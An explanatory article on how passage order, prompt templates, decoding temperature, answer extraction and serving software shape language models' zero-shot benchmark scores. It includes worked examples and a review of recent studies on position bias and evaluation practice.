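# How passage order and decoding temperature affect language models' zero-shot accuracy scores

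## What a zero-shot accuracy score is

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, each based on the text before it. People compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly. Accuracy is zero-shot when the prompt (the text given to the model) contains instructions and a question but no solved examples of the task. Many tests also put source material in the prompt, such as documents from a search engine, because many products built on language models do the same.

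Besides the model, whoever runs such a test chooses settings such as the order of the passages in the prompt and the rule for selecting each output token. Either setting can change individual answers and therefore the accuracy score.

### A test with 400 questions

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two models, A and B, is better at answering questions from supplied text. The evaluator has 400 questions, each with a reference answer and five separate paragraph-length passages. Exactly one passage, called the gold passage, contains the answer. A question and its five passages together are called an item. For example, one item might ask what year a town's library opened. The gold passage gives the year as 1924, and another passage mentions a school that opened in 1931.

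Five passages have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orderings. Each question counts for a quarter of a percentage point, so a two-point gap between A and B is a difference of eight questions. This design is common. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a larger version in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, with 20 documents per question and the answer in one of them.

### Building the prompt

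A template is a fixed pattern of text with slots. For each item a script drops the instructions, the passages and the question into the slots, and the result is a single string. Li and colleagues write the step as

x_π = φ(q, s_π(1), s_π(2), …, s_π(K))

where q is the question, the s terms are the K passages, π is the ordering and φ is the template. The notation keeps apart two things that a file of finished prompts runs together, namely the wording and the order. The template settles whether the question comes before or after the passages, whether the passages carry numbers, and what form the answer should take. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, the units that the model works with: words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks.

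The terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot", as applied to prompts, come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A few-shot prompt shows the model several solved examples before the real question, without any further training. The GPT-3 tests typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the model's context window. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction in ordinary language. The paper describes this as potentially "unfairly hard", since an instruction may leave the format unclear. For example, a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres doesn't specify which columns to include.

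Leaving out solved examples removes a source of variation, because an evaluator who uses them has to choose which ones to include and what order to put them in. The order alone can change accuracy a great deal. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite an early result in which reordering the examples moved GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4% on a test of judging sentiment. Newer models can be sensitive to order too. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,000 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU with the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, though five orders on one model are not enough to establish how typical that spread is.

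A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, but nearly everything else about it can vary. Its wording may matter more than a few-shot prompt's, because solved examples also show a model how to lay out its answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that on mathematics problems, examples mainly helped recent strong models with this layout and did little for their reasoning, though weaker and older models still gained from them. Zero-shot scores had been too low because the prompt asked for the final answer in a box, while common marking scripts took the last number in the response. Once the researchers fixed the script, zero-shot prompting did as well as few-shot prompting or better in most of their comparisons.

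The same model can score differently on two reasonable zero-shot templates. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compared two on a science benchmark, using models that are now old. One template gave only the question, and the test compared the probability of each answer's text. The other listed lettered options. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with the first and 81.3% with the second, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%. A zero-shot setup also leaves the order of the passages unspecified, and in some models that order changes average accuracy.

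The instructions may also ask the model to show its reasoning. Wei and colleagues call a series of intermediate reasoning steps a chain of thought, and they elicited it with solved examples that spelled out the steps. Adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" often has a similar effect without examples, so chain-of-thought prompting can be zero-shot. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer by default. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes such models as using the extra computation in these long chains to solve harder problems.

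### From logits to tokens

Given the prompt, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative. A decoding rule uses the logits to choose one token, the software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position.

Most decoding rules start by converting logits into probabilities. The standard formula, which appears in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), includes a temperature T:

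p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing one token's probability by another's gives a version that is easier to read:

p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T)

The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the gap between their logits, which temperature widens or narrows. In the library question, suppose for simplicity that each year is a single token. The model assigns a logit of 4 to "1924", 3 to "1931" and 1 to "The", and every other token's logit is low enough to ignore.

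| Temperature | "1924" | "1931" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

At temperature 1, the software draws the wrong year about one time in four, and at 0.2, less than one time in a hundred. The tokens rank in the same order in every row. If "1931" had the highest logit, lowering the temperature would have made the wrong answer more frequent.

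At T = 0 the formula is undefined because it divides by zero, but it has a limit. As T approaches zero, the ratio of any less probable token's probability to the top token's also approaches zero, so in the limit the top token has all the probability. (If two tokens tie exactly for the top, the limit splits the probability between them, and the software needs a rule for breaking the tie.) Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, which *Reframing Data Value for Large Language Models Through the Lens of Plausibility* (2024) describes as sampling from a distribution that puts probability 1 on the top token. Engines therefore treat a temperature of zero as greedy decoding.

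The effect of a temperature setting depends on the program that runs the model. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program, a temperature of zero means greedy sampling, according to the documentation. The code raises any temperature between zero and 0.01 to 0.01, because dividing by a very small number can cause numerical errors, so an evaluator who enters 0.001 to approximate zero gets sampling at 0.01. If the evaluator doesn't set a temperature, vLLM may use the code's default of 1.0.

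Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but the resulting answer need not be the most probable one overall. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a very probable word may follow a less probable one, which greedy decoding would skip. Greedy decoding can also give different answers on different runs, since tiny numerical differences can change which logit is highest.

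Two other settings shorten the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales them the same way. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-p is 0.5, so only A and B stay in the draw. Neither setting affects greedy decoding, because both always keep the most probable token.

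A repetition penalty does matter, because it changes the logits. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, used greedy decoding in all 104 of its runs, but 96 had a repetition penalty of 1.05 and eight had none. Reporting only "greedy" would have hidden this difference. In a test with passages, the penalty could harm accuracy because vLLM also applies it to tokens in the prompt, including the answer in the gold passage.

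Temperature is hardly the relevant control for some reasoning models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that temperature and other sampling settings have become less prominent in the more advanced ones, such as the GPT-5 family. Its experiments specified reasoning parameters for those models and left temperature unset. An evaluator's record of decoding settings for such a model needs to include those parameters, and a temperature only where one applies.

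### Extracting and marking the answer

Generation stops when the model produces an end-of-answer token or the output reaches a length limit. This limit can strongly affect the score. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and changed only the limit. Accuracy rose from 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens, where almost every response stopped before it reached an answer, to 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Reasoning models need a higher limit still. In a separate run with the same model's reasoning mode switched on, a limit of 256 tokens left an average of zero tokens for the answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. The default limit in vLLM's code is 16 tokens, which might be enough for a short answer such as "1924" but would cut off almost any explanation.

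The model's output is text, so a second program, the extractor, has to find the answer in it. The extractor usually also removes commas, units or stray punctuation. For multiple-choice questions, the rule can be quite simple. The extractor in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* looks for an answer in parentheses or after an explicit answer phrase. If it finds neither, it takes the last valid standalone option letter. Free-text answers leave more room for error. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same saved set of GSM8K responses. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%, partly because it picked up numbers from the middle of the working.

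Some multiple-choice tests skip extraction and count the possible answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. This works only if the test reads the probabilities at the right place in the output. In another of Verma's comparisons, extracting the answer from generated text gave 77.20% on MMLU, while reading the probabilities of the option letters at the first position of a chat-style response gave 21.10%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. For the 400 questions, whose answers are names, dates and short phrases, the evaluator has the model generate text and extracts the answer from it.

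Finally, the evaluator marks each extracted answer. The simplest rule, exact match, gives 1 if the answer equals the reference answer and 0 if it does not. The evaluator adds up the 400 marks and divides by 400.

### The inputs behind a percentage

Put together, these steps make the score a function of six inputs:

accuracy = f(model, items, template, ordering, decoding settings, serving stack)

| Input | What the evaluator has to fix in the 400-question test |
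|---|---|
| Model | A or B, in an exact version |
| Items | The questions, reference answers and passages |
| Template | The instructions and layout, with the rules for extracting and marking answers |
| Ordering | Which of the 120 arrangements each item uses |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties, output limit and any reasoning parameters |
| Serving stack | Hardware, numerical precision and the software that runs the model |

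Extraction and marking belong with the template because they have to match it, as the boxed-answer case showed. A run is one pass of the model over an item with all of these fixed. Even with them fixed, the function doesn't return a single number above temperature zero, because a second set of runs draws different tokens and may produce a different percentage.

Of the inputs that affect a score, the serving stack, the software used to run the model, is the one readers are least likely to find in a paper. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only this software and kept the weights, prompts, greedy decoding and hardware the same. One small reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K differed by as much as 16.6 points between serving programs. They also surveyed about 35,000 machine-learning papers. According to Verma's account of the survey, about 9,000 used locally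 run language models, and of those that released no code, only about 36% named the serving software in the text.

A leaderboard row that lists a model's name, a benchmark's name and a percentage specifies at most two of the six inputs. To attribute a difference in score between A and B to the models, the evaluator needs the other five inputs to be the same for both, or at least comparable. An evaluator who runs open models on their own machines can mostly ensure this by being careful. If A and B are available only through their developers' online services, the evaluator can send both the same prompts but can't control the serving stacks and may not be able to find out what they are.

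## Deciding what the score should represent

The evaluator still has to choose orderings and decoding settings for the 400 questions, and the right choice depends on what the score is for. Government testing bodies give similar advice in *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide is for outside evaluators, who test models that other organisations built. It asks them to decide first why they are running a test, because the purpose "shapes every decision that follows".

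### Four targets

Suppose for now that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Let y_i(π) be 1 if the model answers item i correctly with its passages in ordering π, and 0 if it doesn't. With N items and 120 orderings of each item's passages, the evaluator can choose from at least four scores.

| Target | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under one stated configuration | (1/N) Σ_i y_i(π_i), where π_i is the one ordering chosen for item i |
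| Average accuracy over orderings | (1/N) Σ_i (1/120) Σ_π y_i(π) |
| Worst-case accuracy | (1/N) Σ_i min_π y_i(π) |
| Best performance | max_s A(s), where A(s) is the accuracy when procedure s applies to every item |

Accuracy under one stated configuration suits a company choosing between models A and B for an existing product. If the product's search engine lists the best match first, the test should do the same. The order then carries information, so a model may be right to give the first passage slightly more weight than the last. An average over shuffled passages would include orders that the product doesn't use.

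Average accuracy across orderings is the better target when the order is arbitrary, for example because a script happened to save the five passages in that sequence. A score from one such ordering depends partly on chance. Worst-case accuracy counts an item as correct only if the model gets it right in every ordering, which matters when a single wrong answer has serious consequences or when someone else controls the order.

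The choice of target can decide which model wins. Suppose the evaluator runs every item in five orderings, with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items right in all five orderings | 280 | 330 |
| Items right in some orderings | 80, each in four of the five | 10, each in two of the five |
| Items right in none | 40 | 60 |
| Average accuracy | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 70.0% | 82.5% |

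A is better on average, but B is better in the worst case. If A's 80 unstable items all fail in the same ordering, A scores 70% in that ordering and 90% in the other four, so an evaluator who ran only one ordering could have ranked either model higher. If the failures are spread evenly, A scores 86% in every ordering, and the five scores don't show that 80 items are unstable.

"Worst case" can mean the lowest score from any one ordering or the share of items answered correctly in every ordering, and the two can differ widely. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, reordered the answer options of multiple-choice questions rather than passages. The same calculation applies to passages. Across six option orders, gemma4-31b, an open model from Google, scored between 87.3% and 88.6%, but it answered only 80.3% of the questions correctly in all six. That share can fall but not rise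 as an evaluator adds orders, so it is hard to interpret without the number of orders.

Evaluators usually measure a model's best performance when they are worried about misuse, because a low score from a poor prompt would be falsely reassuring. The Network uses the term "capability elicitation" for raising the score by adjusting prompts and settings after training, until the test measures the ability at the level that matters. These adjustments can't depend on the answer key. Parupudi also found that gemma4-31b got 98% of the questions right in at least one of 26 configurations, but nobody could reach that score in practice without knowing which configuration to trust on each question. Sorting passages by a search engine's relevance score is legitimate, but putting the gold passage where the model uses it best is cheating, because it requires knowing which passage is gold.

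### An experiment with 26 configurations

Parupudi mainly asked how far an evaluator's choices can change a ranking of models. Parupudi gave 12 open models from four families the same 3,679 four-option questions from four benchmarks, zero-shot and with greedy decoding, and changed only the harness, the software that builds the prompts, runs the model and marks the answers. Four prompt templates labelled the options with letters or digits and ended in different instructions. Each ran with six option orders, which makes 24 configurations. Two other configurations generated no text and instead took the option whose wording had the highest average log-probability per token.

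The ranking changed considerably across configurations. Under the reference configuration, which used plain letters and the original option order, gemma4-31b came first with 88.0%. Its lowest score in another configuration was 30.6%. The older mixtral-8x7b went from eleventh place to first, qwen3-14b ranged from first to seventh, and gemma4-12b from second to twelfth. On average, switching from the reference configuration to another reversed the order of about 29% of the 66 model pairs. Four models came first at least once. gemma4-31b did so in 16 configurations and qwen3-14b in eight, typically by about 100 questions or more. The other two each came first only once, and narrowly, by one question and by three.

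Changing the option order lowered scores the least. The 12 models averaged about 75% accuracy under the reference configuration. They answered 60% of the questions correctly in all six option orders, 40% under all four templates, and 31% under both the reference method and the two probability-based methods.

Some of the change in scores may have little to do with what the models know. With the options in their original order, gemma4-31b scored 88.0% with plain letters but at most 60.2% with digits. However, the letter template ended by asking for "the letter only", while the digit template ended with just "Answer (1-4):". The harness stopped every response after eight tokens and marked it wrong if it found no answer, so a model that started with an explanation could be marked wrong on a question it understood. For the letter templates, the harness capitalized each response before looking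 for a letter from A to D, so it could count the word "a" as a choice of option A. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work.

Parupudi then looked at which questions caused the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. A question is robust for a model if its mark stays the same in all 26 configurations, and fragile if the mark changes. On questions robust for both models in a pair, the models were practically tied. Five of the 11 pairs had identical marks, and four differed on a single question. Fragile questions accounted for 95.7% of the gap in an average pair. This result is the basis for the paper's subtitle, *Modern LLM Leaderboards Are Manufactured by Config-Fragile Items*.

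The subtitle does not follow from that figure. In an average pair, only about 154 of the 3,679 questions, or 4%, were robust for both models. If the gap between two models were spread evenly over the benchmark, the other 96% of questions would account for 96% of it, which is almost exactly what Parupudi found. Pooling the questions from all the pairs gives 99.7%, which is more than an even spread would give, but the definition of a robust question could explain the excess. A robust question separates two models only if one is right in all 26 configurations and the other is wrong in all 26. A model that is guessing will rarely be wrong every time. Even a model that always picked the first option would be right at least once on every question across the six orders. Questions that the better model knows and the weaker one guesses therefore end up among the fragile ones.

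Parupudi also counts the gap between mixtral-8x7b and llama3.2-3b as manufactured, even though mixtral-8x7b led by 8.2 points under the reference configuration and did not fall behind in any of the other 25. The number of reversals is better evidence for the title's broader point about neutrality, at least for models that are close together. In nine of the 11 pairs, the lower-ranked model came out ahead in at least eight configurations. The point about neutrality also depends on accepting all 26 configurations as equally reasonable, including any whose format a model fails to follow.

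Parupudi does not claim that the models are equally capable, and recommends comparing them on the questions that are robust for both. That would be a poor rule for the 400-question test because, at the proportions in this experiment, it would leave between 8 and 37 questions and remove most of the difference between the models.

### Identical settings or recommended settings

Developers often recommend decoding settings for their models. If model A's developer recommends a temperature of 1 and model B's recommends 0.6, the evaluator can follow both recommendations or use the same temperature for both models.

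The best argument for identical settings is that they make a gap in score easier to attribute to the models. They also leave less room for favouritism. In Parupudi's experiment, any of four models could come first depending on which configuration was used for all of them, and an evaluator who can pick a different configuration for each model has even more freedom. A developer might even have chosen its recommended settings by testing them on the same benchmark. Many people also replace one model with another without changing the rest of their software, and a test with identical settings reproduces their situation.

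Supporters of recommended settings can answer that the same temperature doesn't affect all models equally. Temperature divides the logits, whose size varies between models. Suppose model B's logits are half of model A's for every token. At a temperature of 0.7, B then has the probabilities that A would have at 1.4, because (z/2)/0.7 = z/1.4. If A has the logits from the library example, A would produce the correct year 80% of the time and B 62%, although both rank the tokens identically. Flatter probabilities are a real property of B, but its users can correct for them by changing one number, and they probably will if the developer tells them to. A shared prompt can affect models just as unevenly, as the digit labels did with gemma4-31b. Some models also reject temperature settings altogether, so no single value can be set for every model.

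A test with identical settings shows what happens when someone replaces model A with model B and changes nothing else. A test with recommended settings shows how the models compare when people use them as their developers advise. Neither measures each model's best performance, which requires tuning the prompt and settings for each model with about equal effort. An evaluator with enough resources can run both tests. If the same model leads in both, the choice of settings doesn't affect which model to pick, but if different models lead, readers need both results.

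Passage order carries no information in the 400-question test, so the score should represent average accuracy over orderings. Models A and B should still be tested on the same set of orderings for each item. Otherwise, one model might get the gold passage in an easier position more often.

### What official guidance recommends

The Network separates marking answers from generating them. Marking should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. How far to standardise the prompt and settings depends on the goal. An evaluator comparing how models respond to a particular prompt should hold it constant, while one testing what a model can do may need to adapt it, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities. Running the same script on every response doesn't make marking comparable unless the script reliably finds both models' answers.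 Parupudi's eight-token limit shows how a uniform rule could fail to do that.

Evaluators who adjust anything should do so on items that don't count toward the final score. Otherwise they may pick settings that happen to suit the scored questions, and the score will be too high. The Network calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests looking closely at two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping 20–30% for the final test, with no overlap. Here, that would leave only 80 to 120 of the 400 questions for the final test, so each would count for about a percentage point, and a two-point gap between A and B would be a difference of about two questions. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. Evaluators might do better to write another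 hundred questions for tuning.

The Network recommends no particular temperature. Evaluators should record and justify their choice, along with top-p and top-k, and should expect some variation even at temperature zero, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests. Where the budget allows, they should run each item several times to measure the variation from sampling, and report the number of runs. For reasoning models, they should also report the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering.

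For the targets above, the advice is to report mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. A score's meaning also depends on how repeated runs are combined. If a model gets an item right in two of five runs, the item adds 0.4 to the total under a mean, nothing under a majority vote, and 1 under pass@5, which requires only one success in five attempts.

In the Network's view, evaluators should save more than the mean score. They should also save the complete inputs and outputs, the model version, provider, code version and all relevant settings. They should label each run as debugging, development or final, so that anyone who later finds several sets of results can tell which one the evaluator had planned to report. The Network doesn't list passage order among the settings, but the saved inputs would preserve it.

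The guide draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary, voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. They cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The Network's guide still linked to the draft in July. In late November, the NIST centre responsible for the draft was seeking comments on a different document, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

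In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a group of Princeton University researchers argued that NIST should treat reliability as an objective alongside capability. The January draft presents the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they want reports to include worst-case results and the variation on each task. They also quote the draft's warning that a statistical analysis may leave out factors that can shift the results, such as prompt format. Passage order can be another such factor.

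Their main argument is that accuracy hides the difference between a model that always fails on the same tasks and one that fails unpredictably. One model might be right every time on 280 of the 400 questions and never on the rest, while another has a 70% chance of being right on each question in each run. Both have an expected accuracy of 70%. Over five independent runs, the first gets 70% of the questions right in all five, and the second only about 17%, since 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168. Only the first model's users can learn which questions not to give it.

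The evidence behind the comment comes from AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, so the size of the effects may not carry over to short questions about five passages. The Princeton University researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and call their findings preliminary. They found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. Their protocol runs each task five times, which would mean 2,000 runs per model for the 400 questions. However, repeating an unchanged prompt can't reveal an effect of passage order, because the evaluator has to change the input to see one. The closest test in the researchers' proposal reorders the fields in the data an agent reads.

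## How passage order changes average accuracy

Researchers usually test passage order by scoring the model with the gold passage first for every item, then scoring it again with the gold passage in another position. The questions, the other passages and the instructions stay the same. Any change in average accuracy beyond what chance would produce is a position effect.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made this test well known. Its dataset has 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, and one version of the test put 20 passages in each prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from the early days of ChatGPT, got these results:

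| Place of the gold passage | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |

Moving the gold passage from first place to tenth lowered accuracy by 22 points. Accuracy plotted against position forms a U shape, a pattern researchers now call "lost in the middle". The size of the drop already varied a lot between the models tested, all of which are now long out of date. With ten passages, moving the gold passage from first place to fifth lowered accuracy by 15.6 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but by only 4.6 for Claude-1.3 and 4.0 for MPT-30B-Instruct.

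### Why position matters to a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates it over a series of layers. Tokens affect each other through attention, which gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights depend partly on how well the tokens match. In the library item, the question's tokens should give large weights to the passage about the library's opening.

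A model that generates text from left to right has a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Tokens in each passage can therefore draw on the passages before it, so information from the first passage reaches the answer both directly and through every later passage.

A simplified calculation shows how the first passage's influence grows with each layer. Suppose each of the five passages is a single token that gives equal weight to itself and each earlier token. After one layer, the fifth token draws 20% of its information from each passage. After two layers, it draws 46% from the first passage and 4% from its own, because the tokens in between already contain information from the first passage. After three layers, the figures are 67% and 1%.

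Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this result for a network made only of attention layers. After t layers, the share that comes from token j, for any j after the first, is at most

C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. As t grows, this bound shrinks to zero for every token except the first, whatever the text is about. No working model gets that far, because it has a limited number of layers and other components besides attention. But the proof shows that a preference for early text can come from the architecture, even if early text was no more useful in training.

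Position encoding, the part of the model that supplies information about order, tends to favour recent text. In a simple kind, the decay mask, the model subtracts m × d from the match score of two tokens that are d tokens apart. It then converts the scores to weights with the same exponential formula that turns logits into probabilities, so a token's weight falls with distance in proportion to e^(−md). Many current models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which takes the lists of numbers that the model compares and rotates each by an angle that depends on its position. Wu and colleagues show that RoPE can produce a similar but much weaker decay. When the question comes after the passages, either encoding gives the last passage an advantage.

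With a causal mask and a decay mask together, the influence of a token d tokens back is roughly proportional to

(t + d choose d) × e^(−md)

The first factor is the number of routes information can take through the layers, which increases with distance. The second factor is the decay. Their product is largest at a distance of about t/(e^m − 1). With t = 24 layers and m = 0.1, the peak is about 228 tokens back. Doubling the number of layers moves it to 456, while doubling m moves it to 108. This curve has a peak, whereas the U-shaped curve in *Lost in the Middle* has a dip, so in this analysis the architecture alone doesn't explain the U shape.

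The position of the matching item during training can affect which positions a network favours. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to label a query after seeing eight labelled items, at least one of which matched it. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere during training, the networks still favoured early items, and deeper networks favoured them more. When the match was always the first or the last item, two-layer networks with a position encoding learned the U-shaped pattern. No other training arrangement they tested produced it.

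The mixture of tasks a model is trained on can also make its accuracy U-shaped, with higher accuracy at the start and end of the input than in the middle. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), whose paper *Lost in the Middle* shares its main title with the 2023 one, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 words. When the task was to recall the whole list in any order, the models were almost perfectly accurate but tended to start with the first words. When the task was to recall only the last few words, they did better on words near the end. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks had U-shaped accuracy. The larger Llama model remained nearly flawless, although it started its recall from both ends of the list.

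Salvatore and colleagues suggest that ordinary text involves both kinds of demand, since writers may refer back to anything but most often refer to something recent. That is plausible, but the experiments show only that such a mixture is enough to produce a U-shaped curve in small models, not that it causes the curve in models trained on ordinary text.

They also tested whether the early preference requires left-to-right processing. A recurrent network, an older type of model that processes text from left to right, learned to favour the start of the list. T5, a transformer whose encoder can attend in both directions, did not. However, left-to-right processing may not be sufficient. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) compared a transformer with two state-space models, which process text from left to right but carry a running summary instead of using attention. Each prompt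 had ten passages, and each model answered the same 800 questions. The transformer was 5.2 points more accurate with the gold passage at the start than in the middle, while the state-space models were 0.1 and 1.8 points less accurate. All three were 7.5 to 10.5 points more accurate with the gold passage at the end.

The causal mask may produce the early preference partly through attention sinks, tokens at the very start of a prompt that receive large attention weights despite having little meaning. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the attention layers with the strongest sinks, the preference for early words disappeared and overall recall of the word list got worse, but recall of the last few words hardly changed. Those layers may have other functions, though, so disrupting them doesn't isolate the effect of the sinks.

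The prompt template also affects the pattern. In a smaller, 200-question test, Behera and colleagues found that a different template cut the transformer's advantage for the start from 7.0 points to 0.5. Putting the question both before and after the passages gave a state-space model a 10.3-point advantage for the start, up from none. A position effect therefore depends on both the model and the template, and it may change if the evaluator rewrites the instructions.

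Finally, a model may learn a position preference from later training on search results. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) considers training prompts that list wrong passages in search order, with the most convincing ones first. An early passage is then more likely to be convincing but wrong, so the model does best by trusting early passages less. If the prompts instead shuffle the wrong passages and place the gold passage at random, position carries no information and the model does best by ignoring it.

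### Gaps in models from 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a similar test of eight newer models in four languages. Each language had 500 questions, each with 20 passages. Each model answered every question five times, with the gold passage in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th place. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's highest and lowest accuracy across the five places, with reasoning switched off. The number in each Qwen3 model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters.

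| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

None of these gaps is close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to position. The smallest model has the largest gap in every language, but the rest of the table supports the conclusion only weakly. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-8B have the same average gap across the four languages, 4.1 points, although DeepSeek-V4 is about 200 times as large. In Arabic, the three largest models of known size have gaps of 5.5 to 6.3 points, while Qwen3-8B has a gap of 2.3.

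The comparison with 2023 also involves different kinds of wrong passages, as well as different models. The wrong passages in the 2023 test came from a search system, so they were about subjects similar to the question's. Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same dataset. A random passage is unlikely to mention another building that opened in the same town, so a model can usually rule it out.

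Training on longer texts may account for some of the improvement. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked the probability that Hunyuan-A13B, an open model, assigned to correct answers in texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens during extra training of this kind. Early on, the probability was much lower when the relevant text was 30–80% of the way through. This difference shrank considerably as training continued.

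Li and colleagues also switched on the reasoning modes of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Accuracy then varied less with position, and they describe reasoning models as "nearly immune" to position bias. For tests with passages, they show this only in a graph of two models, without giving numbers for the gaps in accuracy. In English, those models had gaps of only 2.1 and 2.7 points before reasoning was switched on, so reasoning could not have reduced them by much.

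To see how reasoning helped, the researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38.4% of these cases, the model without reasoning had failed to resolve a conflict between passages. In another 27.7%, it had cited supporting passages but missed the most relevant one, and the remaining cases had no clear explanation. The result makes sense, because a model can use a long chain of thought to compare passages before it answers. But the sample leaves out any questions on which reasoning made the answers worse.

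### Chance can produce a two-point gap

The gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across gold passage positions will average above zero even if position has no effect. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% wherever the gold passage is. Its measured accuracies at five positions will still differ by chance, and the gap can't be negative because it is the highest minus the lowest. Testing more positions makes the average gap larger.

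The size of this chance gap depends heavily on whether the positions share the same questions. If each position had a different set of 500 questions, one set might happen to be easier than another. Li and colleagues avoided this by using the same 500 questions at every position, so only questions that the model gets right at some positions and wrong at others can affect the gap.

The next table uses a normal approximation to show the differences in accuracy that chance alone would produce with five positions and 500 questions. For rows with shared questions, the calculation assumes that any two positions receive different marks on the stated percentage of questions, and that neither position tends to do better.

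| Design | Average gap from chance | Gap that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions at each position, 70% accuracy | 4.8 points | 7.9 points |
| Same questions, 20% of marks differ | 3.3 points | 5.5 points |
| Same questions, 10% of marks differ | 2.3 points | 3.9 points |
| Same questions, 5% of marks differ | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |

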